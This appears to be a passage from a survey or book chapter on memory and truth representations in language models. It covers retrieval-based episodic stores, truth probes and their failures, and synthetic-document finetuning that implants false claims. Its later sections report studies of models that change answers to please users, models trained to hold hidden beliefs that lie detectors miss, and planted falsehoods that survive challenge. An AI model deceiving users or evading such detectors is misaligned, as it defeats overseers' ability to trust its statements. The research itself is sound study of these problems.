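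The experiment leaves out the hardest part of remembering, because the researchers chose the relevant document for the model. Lampinen and colleagues call this "oracle" retrieval and acknowledge that a real system would often fail to find the right document. The benefit also may not come from *episodic* memory. A sentence from an encyclopedia would have worked just as well, since the model didn't need to know when it had first seen the fact. The result does show that keeping an original record intact is useful, because nobody can predict every question that training should prepare a model to answer.

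Liu and Kim (2026), in *Does Episodic Memory Help Close the Lexical Frequency Gap*, tested a system that searches for its own examples. They gave GPT-2 XL a store of training passages and blended its predictions with the words that had followed in the most similar passages. Its accuracy at choosing the grammatical version of sentences with relative clauses rose from 41% to 70% when the words were rare and from 89% to 95% when they were common, so the gap shrank from 48 points to 25. Here too, the retrieved examples helped mainly because they had the right grammatical structure, whatever occasion they came from.

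### Adding a dated record

An agent that works with someone for months needs a record that includes dates and outlasts each conversation. Shu, Jonnalagedda and colleagues (2026), in *REMem*, describe a system that builds one. After a conversation, a language model writes short summaries of events with their dates, such as "[19 Dec 2023] John got an amazing deal with a renowned outdoor gear company". It converts phrases such as "last week" into calendar dates and extracts fact triples, with start and end times where possible. The software links the summaries and facts in a graph. It keeps contradictory entries, so the agent can look up what someone said before they changed their mind.

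To answer a question, the agent searches the graph by meaning or by exact words, limits the results to a time period if necessary, and follows links to related events. It can repeat these steps until it has enough evidence. For example, to find out which of two pets someone adopted more recently, it can look up both adoptions and compare their dates.

The researchers compared REMem with the same language model, GPT-4.1 mini, reading the entire record in its context window:

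| Test | REMem, several searches | REMem, one search | Full text in context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling events from conversations (LoCoMo) | 76.2 | 77.5 | 76.7 |
| Reasoning about the order and timing of facts (Test of Time) | 93.1 | 72.5 | 79.7 |

The store made almost no difference to recall when the whole conversation fitted in the window, but it used far fewer tokens. On LoCoMo, each question took an average of 26,000 tokens with the full text, 9,000 with repeated searches and 900 with a single search. The store improved reasoning about time more than recall, and that gain depended on repeated searches. When Shu and colleagues removed the event summaries and left only the fact triples, the LoCoMo score fell from 76.2 to 48.9. Bare propositions evidently left out much of what people ask about past events.

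REMem still makes mistakes about time. In a sample of 100 errors on another test, 42 involved matching the right person or organisation to the wrong period. It also recognised only 56.8% of the LoCoMo questions that had no answer in the conversations. Its summaries omit details, which the agent can't recover unless someone has kept the original conversation.

### Is a stored text a memory of an experience?

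One objection is that these systems store text rather than experiences. A note in REMem is like a diary entry, and someone who knows about an event only from their diary doesn't remember it. In some cases the agent may not have taken part in the event.

The keys and values in the context window are a better candidate for a memory trace, because the model produced them by reading the text. They could be a memory of that reading. The people who took the order test likewise remembered reading about Roger Ackroyd's murder, which they hadn't witnessed. If an agent has run a program or sent a message, the text in its window may also describe something the agent did.

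But the cache depends only on the text. If a developer pastes in an invented conversation, the model computes the same keys and values as it would if the conversation had taken place. It can then answer questions about an exchange that never happened. People can have false memories too, but nobody can give them a complete and detailed one just by handing them a transcript. Also, none of these experiments tests for a sense of reliving the past.

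The other main objection is that nothing passes from the context window or an external store into the weights unless someone trains the model again. According to the complementary learning systems theory of human memory, the hippocampus quickly records particular experiences, and the cortex gradually extracts general knowledge from them, partly because the brain replays them. Without that second step, an agent that has saved notes on a hundred conversations has to find the right note each time. Pink and colleagues (2025) argue that agents should periodically transfer such records into their weights, but they leave open how to do this without damaging older knowledge.

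This objection concerns how a model's different memories work together, so the context window could still be episodic. K.C. kept most of his general knowledge after losing his memory of events, and a system with the opposite problem could remember events without learning anything general from them. Retraining on the records also wouldn't preserve everything, because a model that learns "A is B" in training often can't infer "B is A".

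## Do a model's activations separate true statements from false ones?

A model's training text and context window both contain false claims as well as true ones. A database of such claims could have a column marking each one true or false. Researchers have looked for something comparable inside language models, and since 2022 they have repeatedly found that activations differ systematically between true and false sentences.

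The experimenter shows the model a whole sentence, such as "The city of Paris is in France", records activations near the end of it, and gives them to a probe that predicts whether the sentence is true. The probe doesn't inspect the weights, so it can't show that the model stored the fact with a label marking it as true. The model might instead retrieve Paris's location while processing the sentence and compute whether the sentence matches. Something like this probably happens at least some of the time, because probes can also tell correct sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" from incorrect ones, and a model is unlikely to store every sum separately.

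### The difference between two averages

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) wrote sets of short, uncontroversial sentences, half of them true, and ran them through Meta's LLaMA-2 models. Each set followed a template, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", "The Spanish word '[word]' means '[English word]'" or "[number] is larger than [number]".

Marks and Tegmark used activation patching to decide where to put the probe. They prompted the model to label the sentence "The city of Chicago is in Canada" as TRUE or FALSE, then copied in activations from a run with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", one position and layer at a time. The swap pushed the answer towards TRUE at three places: the city's name, the end of the sentence and the end of the prompt. The activations at the name probably identify the city, and those at the end of the prompt already contain the answer.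 They therefore studied the activations at the end of the sentence, where the model has processed the whole claim but has not yet begun to answer.

Their simplest probe needs only two averages. Let μ₊ be the mean activation for true sentences and μ₋ the mean for false ones. The truth direction and the score of a new activation *x* are

θ = μ₊ − μ₋

score(*x*) = θ·*x*

The researchers first subtract the overall mean from every activation, so a positive score counts as "true" and a negative one as "false". The sigmoid function σ can turn the score into a probability.

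Real activations have thousands of entries, but two are enough for an example:

| Sentence | Truth | Activation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | true | (1, 3) | 14 |
| Rome is in Italy | true | (1, 1) | 6 |
| Paris is in Italy | false | (−1, −1) | −6 |
| Rome is in France | false | (−1, −3) | −14 |

The mean is (1, 2) for the true sentences and (−1, −2) for the false ones, so θ is (2, 4). The score for "Paris is in France" is 2 × 1 + 4 × 3 = 14.

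Most probes instead use logistic regression, which finds the direction that best separates true statements from false ones. If the sentences also vary in some other way, and that variation overlaps with the truth direction, logistic regression shifts the probe's direction to reduce the interference. This improves the classification but can point the probe away from the direction that represents truth. The difference of means doesn't include this adjustment, but Marks and Tegmark added a correction for the other variation when they tested it on more sentences of the kind it was trained on, much as ROME uses C⁻¹ to protect other keys.

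In the two larger models, with 13 and 70 billion parameters, probes trained on one kind of sentence often worked on quite different kinds.

### Finding a direction without labels

A difference of means requires someone to know which training sentences are true. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method meant to work even where people can't supply the answers. CCS relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

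For each yes-or-no question, the researchers write one version answered "Yes" and another answered "No", and record the model's activations for both. The two versions always differ in their last word, which would be an easy difference for a probe to find. To remove it, they subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" version and the average "No" activation from every "No" version. They then look for a direction that turns the activations into probabilities of being true, p₊ for the "Yes" version and p₋ for the "No" version, and that minimises the average over all questions of

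L = [p₊ − (1 − p₋)]² + [min(p₊, p₋)]²

The first part, the consistency term, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, so a probe that always outputs 0.5 would satisfy it. The second part, the confidence term, is zero when at least one of the probabilities is zero, so a probe that labels everything false would satisfy it.

| p₊ | p₋ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
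| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows have opposite answers but the same loss, so CCS can sort answers into two groups without showing which group is true. Burns and colleagues describe a way to identify the true group in principle, but in their tests they used whichever labelling was more accurate, so no score on a test set could fall below 50%.

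Averaged across five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own preferred answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. Another test put several wrongly answered questions before the real one. This had little effect on most of the models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of CCS on the same model was 82.1% without the wrong answers and 83.8% with them. This suggests that UnifiedQA's activations still distinguished the right answers when its output didn't, though the evidence comes from one model.

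CCS can fail because truth isn't the only property that flips between the two versions. Suppose every prompt mentions what a character, Alice, thinks. Exactly one of the two answers agrees with Alice, so a probe that detects agreement with her has a loss of zero, even if she is always wrong. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that once researchers remove the difference between "Yes" and "No", CCS tends to find the next most prominent difference, which may not be knowledge.

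The confidence term also pushes the probe towards "true" or "false" even when the model has no information about the question. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) argues that existing methods rest on three flawed assumptions and proposes a probe with more than two classes.

### Why the word "not" broke early probes

The first probes seemed to do well until researchers tested them on negated sentences. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained a small neural network to detect false statements from a model's activations and reported high accuracy, but their sentences contained no negations. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann tested that method and CCS on LLaMA 30B and found that both "fail to generalize in very basic ways". In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), they recalled that the probes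 did not generalize to negated sentences at all, even after some training on other negated sentences.

The two-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Suppose the first number in each activation reflects whether the sentence is true, and the second reflects whether the city and the country belong together. The two always agree for plain sentences, so the probe can use either, but they disagree when the sentence is negated. "Rome is not in France" is true but pairs a city with the wrong country, so its activation might be (1, −2), which scores 2 − 8 = −6. "Rome is not in Italy" is false and might have the activation (−1, 2), which scores 6. The probe gets both wrong because it gives the second number more weight.

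Training on plain and negated sentences together solves the problem in this example. The second numbers average to zero, so the means become (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and θ becomes (2, 0), which classifies all the sentences correctly. Marks and Tegmark likewise found that probes generalised better when trained on sentences together with their opposites.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler proposed a more general version of this repair in *Truth is Universal* (2024). They described a two-dimensional space within the activations, in which one direction separates true sentences from false ones whether or not they contain "not", and another separates them the opposite way round when they are negated. A probe trained only on sentences without "not" learns a mixture of the two directions.

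### Early and middle layers

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a separate probe at every layer, mainly in the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true sentence gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. A perfect probe scores 1, guessing scores 0.5, and a probe that ranks every false sentence above every true one scores 0.

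By layer 4, a probe trained on plain sentences about cities could classify other plain sentences as true or false almost perfectly. On negated sentences, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had close to 0 accuracy, because the feature they had learned tracked truth in plain sentences but falsehood in negated ones. In the middle layers, probes trained on the same plain sentences classified the negated ones well.

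Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variation in the activations lay along each of Bürger's two directions. At layer 7, the reversing direction accounted for about 38% and the general one for about 10%. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about a third. In later layers, the general direction accounted for more than the reversing one. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional space reflects a transitional stage in the model's processing rather than a universal property of truth directions.

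We can reproduce the recovery in the example by tripling the first number. Plain sentences then give θ = (6, 4), and "Rome is not in France", at (3, −2), scores 18 − 8 = 10, which correctly classifies it as true.

Marks and Tegmark had seen a similar sequence in LLaMA-2-13B. In early layers, the direction separating true from false sentences about cities was opposite to the one for their negations. In later layers, the two directions were at right angles, and then they lined up. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the early layers represent a "close association" between a city and a country. The model would then first retrieve the association between Rome and Italy, as a key-value memory would allow, and process "not" afterwards. If so, the model computes whether the sentence is true while processing it, and the weights need to store only the association.

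Even in the middle layers, these probes can generalize poorly to longer counting and arithmetic problems. Poulis and colleagues tested sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe trained on lists of two cities scored only 0.57 on lists of five. One trained on the longer lists scored 0.82, so the activations did contain information about the right answer, but along a different direction. Probes trained on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three. Some of these failures may be due to the model rather than the probes, since the researchers didn't check whether it could do the tasks, and it had to finish the calculation by the end of the sentence.

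Poulis and colleagues also found that when they put "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual sentence, the truth direction was almost at right angles to the one they had found without the question. A control with matching final punctuation gave similar results, so the last character did not explain the difference.

### Could the wording alone explain the results?

A probe might succeed by using clues in the text that have nothing to do with the model's knowledge. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) measured how accurate classifiers could be using such clues alone. He trained them on only the letters and short word sequences in Marks and Tegmark's sentences, without using a language model. He calls the resulting accuracy a floor, which a probe has to beat before its score is evidence about the model.

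For most kinds of sentence, the floor was near the 50% expected from guessing, but for number comparisons it was 97% to 99%. The numbers ran from 51 to 99, so a sentence that begins "Ninety-eight is larger than" is almost certain to be true, and a classifier can learn this from the wording. A probe trained and tested on such sentences therefore shows almost nothing about the model.

Moving to a different kind of sentence is a better test, because clues about numbers are useless for Spanish vocabulary. The table compares the floor with Marks and Tegmark's published difference-of-means results:

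| Trained on | Tested on | Wording alone | Probe, 13B model | Probe, 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers, "larger" and "smaller" | Spanish translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Cities, plain and negated | Negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Cities, plain only | Negated cities | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| Numbers, "larger" only | Numbers, "smaller" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

Garg divides a probe's improvement over the floor by the largest possible improvement. In the first row this gives (0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) = 0.94, so the probe achieved 94% of the possible improvement over wording alone. The wording of a number comparison doesn't help to translate *carne*, so this result is strong evidence that the activations for both kinds of sentence have something in common.

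The results in the bottom two rows are much weaker. The classifier that used only wording scored zero because "smaller" reverses every clue it learned from "larger". The probe on the 13B model did barely better. The result for negated cities was worse in the 70B model than in the 13B model, which is surprising if larger models have a more general representation of truth. The choice of layer may be partly responsible. Marks and Tegmark read each model at a single layer, and Poulis and colleagues found that the same training sentences can give opposite results a few layers apart.

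A baseline that uses only wording can't rule out every alternative explanation. The classifier has no information that Paris is in France, so it can't detect that "Paris" and "France" often appear together, but a language model can. A more capable text classifier might also find clues that Garg's missed.

### General and specialised directions

Some studies report one truth direction that works everywhere, and others report separate directions for separate subjects. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that a model can have both. They tested Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on five types of statement:

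- definitions, such as "A triangle has three sides"
- facts about the world, such as the boiling point of water
- logical inferences
- facts within fiction, such as "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor"
- descriptions of behaviour that people generally consider right or wrong, such as "I told the jury the correct information"

A probe trained on any one type worked well on the other four. These probes failed on two kinds of lying, with AUROCs of about 0.55. In one, the model changed its answer to agree with the user. In the other, an instruction to pretend to be dishonest came before the statement. But a probe trained on all the data did well on everything.

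Ying and colleagues separated the general directions from the specialised ones by training a probe on all the data, removing its direction from every activation, and training another on what was left. They repeated this several times, then trained probes on one type of statement at a time. These probes were still accurate on their own type but close to chance on the others. The specialised directions would have been hard to find if the general ones had not been removed first.

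However, a probe that works on every type of statement may be combining several unrelated properties rather than detecting a common one. Suppose true historical statements produce the activation (1, 0) and false ones (−1, 0), while true chemical statements produce (0, 1) and false ones (0, −1). The direction (1, 1) gives every true statement a score of 1 and every false one −1, even though a different number encodes truth for each subject. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their general directions may be combinations like this. The successful transfers are better evidence of a shared property, because the probe wasn't trained on the new type of statement and so training couldn't have added a separate direction for it.

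### Moving activations along the direction

To test whether LLaMA-2 uses the truth direction, Marks and Tegmark added it to the activations of false statements and subtracted it from those of true ones. The prompt showed two Spanish translations labelled TRUE or FALSE and asked for a label on a third. Let D be the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE. For false statements, the size of the effect is

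E = (D after the change − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements)

For example, if D is normally −0.6 for false statements and 0.8 for true ones, and the change raises the value for false statements to 0.5, E is 1.1 / 1.4, or about 0.79. E is 0 if the change leaves D unchanged, and 1 if it makes the model label false statements TRUE as confidently as it normally labels true ones. The effect on true statements is calculated in the same way, with true and false swapped.

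| Source of the direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, plain and negated (difference of means) | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Cities, plain and negated (logistic regression) | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Numbers, "larger" and "smaller" (difference of means) | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text (difference of means) | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

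A direction calculated from sentences about cities could almost completely reverse the model's judgement of statements about Spanish vocabulary. A direction's classification accuracy was a poor guide to how much it changed the model's answers. In the 13B model, the direction from number comparisons classified the Spanish translations with 97% accuracy but changed the answers much less than the cities direction did. Logistic regression classified the translations about as well as the difference of means, but its direction had less than half the effect on false statements.

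The bottom row makes the result harder to interpret. Marks and Tegmark calculated this direction from ordinary text that ended in either a likely or an unlikely word, and it has nothing to do with truth as such. Yet in the 13B model, it had most of the best truth direction's effect on false statements. Truth and probability almost coincide for these translations (their correlation in the 70B model is 0.95), so the test can't show which the model relies on. Negated translations, where truth and probability differ more, would have been more informative.

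The experimenters also asked the model to answer TRUE or FALSE. A model could use the direction for that and ignore it when someone asks what *carne* means. Ying and colleagues tested ordinary factual questions. They added directions to the activations of a smaller Llama model and measured the difference in log-probability between the right answer and a wrong answer of the same type. Specialised directions increased the difference by 0.05 on average, which raises the odds of the right answer over the wrong one by about 5%. The general direction reduced it by 0.07. The effects were smallest when the model initially preferred the wrong answer. The general direction may therefore be useful for detecting false statements without being part of how the model recalls facts.

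### Truth, common opinion or what the model would endorse?

The simplest alternative explanation is that the probes detect likely text rather than truth. "The city of Paris is in France" is both true and more probable than "The city of Paris is in Italy". Negated sentences provide good evidence against this explanation. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B assigns the highest probability of any country to France, which makes the sentence false. For negated statements about Spanish translations, truth and probability have a correlation of −0.89, yet probes trained on plain and negated sentences about cities classified these statements with 96% to 99% accuracy. A probe trained on likely and unlikely text did worse than chance on this kind of data.

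The probes may detect what people commonly accept, which is harder to rule out. Few people write that Paris is not in Italy, but nearly everyone would agree with it. Marks and Tegmark deliberately used uncontroversial sentences, and they acknowledge that they can't separate truth from what most people, or most educated people, believe. Testing a probe on a popular misconception could separate truth from popular opinion, but if the probe classified the misconception as false, the model might still be following what experts write. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, show that a truth direction can arise in training simply because true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements.

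Ying's five types of statement count against the claim that probes detect truth in the strict sense. A statement that Frodo carried something to Mordor isn't literally true, because Frodo doesn't exist, and telling a jury the correct information is honourable rather than true. If a probe trained on facts about the world also separates these from their opposites, the shared property is probably something broader, such as being an acceptable thing to say on the subject. But it can't be just whether people have said the statement. A model can work out that a sum is correct even if nobody has stated it, and a probe that Poulis and colleagues trained on one-step sums had an average AUROC of 0.96 on simple statements about cities.

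The remaining possibility is that the probes detect what the model treats as true. For easy facts, this usually matches what is true, so researchers have to look at cases where a model outputs an answer despite apparently having information against it. In one such case, UnifiedQA, the activations favoured the right answer over the model's output.

Results differ when models change their answers to agree with users. Ying and colleagues asked chat models questions in science and mathematics, then asked again after a supposed expert had stated an answer. They labelled the reply a lie if the model abandoned its original answer for the user's. Probes trained on four of the types of statement, leaving out behaviour, scored 0.74 on this test in the original version of Llama's 70B model, before its developers trained it as a chat assistant, and 0.62 afterwards. In the 8B chat model they scored 0.59.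 If the probes detected an assessment that stayed the same while the model's answer changed, they should have scored much higher. They would score this poorly if they detected what the model was prepared to endorse in that conversation. But the labels may also be wrong, because a model that adopts the answer of a user with a doctorate in mathematics may have revised its assessment rather than lied.

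The test with the dishonest instruction avoids that problem. The model read true and false statements after "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world", and Ying and colleagues counted the true ones as lies because they broke the instruction. A probe would score near 0 if it detected literal truth in every context, since it would get these labels backwards, and near 1 if it detected obedience to the instruction. The actual score of about 0.55 fits neither, so the instruction must have changed the activations that the probe reads. The probe trained on all the data also did well on this test, so it gave the same kind of statement opposite labels depending on the instruction. The property it detects might be better described as honesty in context than as truth.

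In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested lie detectors on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs that contradict what they say. He checked for these beliefs in the models' written reasoning and in tasks left out of the training. When he instead prompted 31 ordinary models, with up to a trillion parameters, to lie, probes detected the lies better in the more capable models. On the 13 trained models, every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse. Only a method that judged the written reasoning remained strong, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, though Cooney notes that his check for the beliefs partly favoured this method.

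These results make it unlikely that current probes detect an internal representation of truth that stays the same regardless of the model's output. For simple factual statements in an ordinary context, the probes do detect more than wording or probability, but general acceptability explains the evidence at least as well as truth does. To distinguish the two, researchers would need false claims that a model's training text consistently presents as true, which they can create by writing the text themselves.

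## Does training store false claims differently from true ones?

The standard training objective for language models measures how well a model predicts text, whether or not the text is true. For each token in the training text, the penalty is −log₂ *p* bits, where *p* is the probability the model gave that token. If the text says that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, a model that gave "visible" a higher probability gets a smaller penalty for that token, even though the sentence is false.

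Training can still favour a distinction between true and false where it improves predictions. Suppose 60% of pages say the Great Wall is invisible from the Moon and 40% say it is visible. With no other clues, a model does best by giving the two words those probabilities, for an average penalty of 0.97 bits. Now suppose half the pages come from science magazines, 90% of which say "invisible", and half from trivia sites, 30% of which do. A model that can tell the two kinds of page apart can reduce the average penalty to 0.68 bits, using only information about which kind of source tends to make which claim.

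### Reliable and unreliable speakers

Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) used this idea in an early account of truth in language models, *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*. They proposed that writers who are usually accurate have other things in common, such as a formal style and agreement on certain facts. They call what these writers have in common a persona. A model can predict text better if it infers which group the writer belongs to.

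One study tested Alpaca, an early chat model, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. A probe used the model's activations for the question, before the model began its answer, to predict whether the answer would be truthful. Its weighted F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was about 65%, better than guessing but far from reliable. Since there was no answer yet, the probe probably picked up the question's style or its false assumptions.

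The researchers then finetuned Alpaca on true answers to 80% of the questions. Truthful answers to the remaining questions rose from 39% to 74%, although those questions concerned unrelated facts. Finetuning on false answers lowered the figure to 10%, and the same amount of training on ordinary quiz questions brought no improvement. Joshi and colleagues infer that finetuning moved the model towards a truthful persona it had already learned. However, the right answer in TruthfulQA is often "no", so the model could have learned to give that answer more often instead. On a separate set of misconceptions, truthful finetuning raised the score from 54% to only 59%, well within the margin of error, while untruthful finetuning lowered it to 31%. The evidence that finetuning can produce a general habit of answering falsely is therefore stronger than the evidence that it can produce a truthful one.

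In a more controlled experiment, Joshi and colleagues trained small transformers on each of two datasets of equations from four invented speakers. Each operator had a true and a false meaning, so applying it to 3 and 2 might give 5 under the true meaning and 1 under the false one. In one dataset, two speakers were mostly right about every operator and two were mostly wrong. In the other, each speaker was right about different operators. Probes predicted truthful answers better in models trained on the first dataset, even for operators left out of the probes' training. Models seem to learn a general truth signal more easily when speakers who are reliable on one subject are also reliable on others.

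### Memorising first, comparing later

A truth signal can develop without cues from style. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel and colleagues assume only that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones.

Their evidence for this assumption in real text is rather weak. In 2,913 news articles, annotators labelled about 2% of events as certainly false, and two events from the same article were both labelled false about twice as often as chance would predict. But such a label usually means that, according to the article, the event did not happen. For example, if an article correctly reports that two companies did not merge, the merger would be labelled false even though the report is true.

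The assumption is easier to study in artificial data. Each training example has two subjects, each followed by an answer, such as "France Paris Italy Rome". In a fraction ρ of the examples, both answers are right. In the others, both are random, as in "France Lima Italy Oslo". A model that ignores the first pair can't do much better than give "Rome" a probability of ρ. A model that checks the first pair can be confident about "Rome" after "France Paris" and spread its prediction over all the answers after "France Lima". When there are many possible answers, checking reduces the average penalty on the second answer by

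H₂(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

This is a full bit if half the examples are true, but only 0.08 bits if 99% are.

Ravfogel and colleagues show how a transformer with a single attention layer and no MLP layer can do the checking. First, it learns an ordinary lookup, in which "France" adds a component for "Paris" to the vector and subtracts one for "France". Later it learns the reverse for answers, so "Paris" adds "France" and subtracts "Paris". Attention then combines the contributions from the subject and its answer:

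France Paris: (Paris − France) + (France − Paris) = 0

France Lima: (Paris − France) + (Peru − Lima) = four leftover components

Layer normalisation, which rescales the vector to a standard length, lets a probe detect this difference. Suppose the vector also has a fixed component that is the same in every example, and that this and the leftover components each have length 1 and are all at right angles. After "France Paris", the vector's length is 1, so the fixed component stays at 1. After "France Lima", the length is √5, or about 2.24, so rescaling shrinks the fixed component to about 0.45. A probe can separate the two cases by checking whether this number is above or below, say, 0.7.

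The same rescaling makes the model less confident about its next answer. After a false pair, the component for "Rome" also shrinks, and the leftover component for "Paris" competes with it.

In this design, the weights don't label any pair as false. "True" means only that a pair matches the answer that usually followed its subject in training. If most examples had paired France with Lima, the model would have treated "France Paris" as the false pair.

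In a version where training adjusted all the weights, with 512 subjects and 99% of examples true, the model memorised the right answers within 1,000 batches but was then just as confident after a false pair as after a true one. The truth signal appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches, roughly when the model became less confident after false pairs. With 99.9% true examples the signal appeared later, and with 100% it didn't appear at all, which makes sense because there was then nothing to gain from checking whether a pair was true.

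Larger models follow this sequence only loosely. Ravfogel and colleagues tested saved versions of Pythia-6.9B, a model trained on ordinary text, on statements that followed either true or false ones. They measured how often the model recalled the right answer and how well a probe could tell which kind of context came before it:

| Training step | Answers recalled | Probe's AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.47 |
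| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.59 |
| 20,000 | 65.5% | 0.75 |
| 60,000 | 77.2% | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.83 |

The probe improved with no sudden jump while the model was still learning the facts. The researchers also found no evidence that normalisation creates the separation in Pythia. They present their mechanism as one possible route to a truth signal, and I think the evidence supports no stronger claim.

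A test on Llama-3-8B supports the broader idea that false context affects later predictions. The model had to name the language a person speaks, and the right answer was 4.55 times less likely after two false sentences than after two true ones. A model that merely continued a pattern of wrong answers would behave similarly. But adding the truth direction to the activations tended to make the right answer more likely even after false sentences, so the direction probably has some influence on the effect.

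### Implanting a false claim

If these accounts are right, a model should treat a false claim as true when its training text presents the claim consistently and little else contradicts it. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested this by implanting claims of four kinds, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B:

| Kind of claim | Example | Conflict with earlier training |
|---|---|---|
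| After the model's knowledge cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | none |
| Before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | reports of the event |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | technical knowledge |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | basic science |

For each claim, the researchers wrote a several-paragraph description of a world in which it was true. They compared three ways of implanting the claim. For prompting, a language model wrote 20 persuasive system prompts, and the researchers kept the best. For editing, they broke the description into single-sentence facts and used AlphaEdit, a newer method in the same family as ROME. For synthetic document finetuning, they trained the model on 40,000 generated documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that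 all treated the claim as true. They mixed these with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

The researchers first checked whether the models used the claim in tasks that didn't mention it. A model with the implanted claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F might have to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's budget for equipment maintenance. Models used all but the egregious false claims consistently after prompting or document training, but not after editing. In one case, the false law of gravity affected a model's estimate of the chance of finding planets around other stars. Another language model graded the answers, and the researchers left out those it judged ambiguous.

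The researchers next challenged the claims in three ways. They told the models that they had just been finetuned on something false and should answer from common sense, asked them to find errors in a text that assumed the claim, and had another model argue against it over four turns. Prompted models often gave up the claim. Models trained on documents usually kept it, though less reliably when the claim was egregiously false. Longer reasoning made no consistent difference in Qwen3-32B. While reasoning about cakes, that model mentioned 350°F as common advice but still settled on 450°F.

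Document-trained models don't seem to be pretending that a false claim is true in the way that a model told to pretend does. Slocum and colleagues told an ordinary model to pretend that the claim was true. It kept up the pretence well on direct questions, but much less well when they also told it to scrutinise its reasoning. The document-trained models didn't show this drop. Still, they accepted some implanted claims only partly. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to critique a text about it.

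The results count against a simple version of the speaker account. The researchers rewrote the documents to attribute the claim to well-known experts and institutions, to invented ones or to nobody, and this made little difference. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the effect on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic. It mattered more that the documents were consistent with one another and stated the claim clearly. This doesn't show that models ignore reliability in general, because all the documents supported the claim and none gave the model a reason to distrust a particular source.

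The claim's plausibility before training also mattered. Slocum and colleagues measured plausibility by the probability the original model gave to the false option in multiple-choice questions. That probability explained nearly 60% of the variation in results on most of their tests.

### Can a probe pick out the implanted claims?

The researchers trained an ordinary truth probe on general-knowledge questions and applied it to the implanted claims. After document training, it usually classified the false claim as true and the fact it replaced as false, except for the most egregious claims. Prompting had much the same effect, even though prompted models often abandoned the claim when challenged, so the probe evidently doesn't measure how firmly a claim is stored. Its response to prompting fits the previous section's suggestion that such probes detect what a model will endorse in the current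 context.

Slocum and colleagues ran a stricter test, looking for any direction that separates implanted falsehoods from genuine knowledge. They implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in Llama 3.1 8B and also tested 20 facts they hadn't implanted. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 topics, tested it on the remaining one and repeated this for every topic. The probe identified most of the false claims, but it missed all those about events after the model's knowledge cutoff and three of the five about events before it.

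The implanted true facts served as a control. Activations can carry traces of training order, so without them a probe might have detected only that a claim came from recent training. Because the probe had to classify the implanted true facts as true, it couldn't rely on a signal common to everything implanted. When the researchers left these facts out, the probe detected more of the false claims about events before the cutoff.

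The control can't rule out signals that accompany only the false claims. To see what the probe was using, the researchers broke it down into features with a sparse autoencoder. Some features concerned truth and falsity, but others responded to hypothetical scenarios, which counted towards "false", or to how normal a text seemed, which counted towards "true". The synthetic documents also contained more words for surprise than ordinary web pages. A document that announces a startling discovery about Roman concrete could give the claim an unusual representation even if the model treats it as true in every other way.

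### Facts supplied in the prompt

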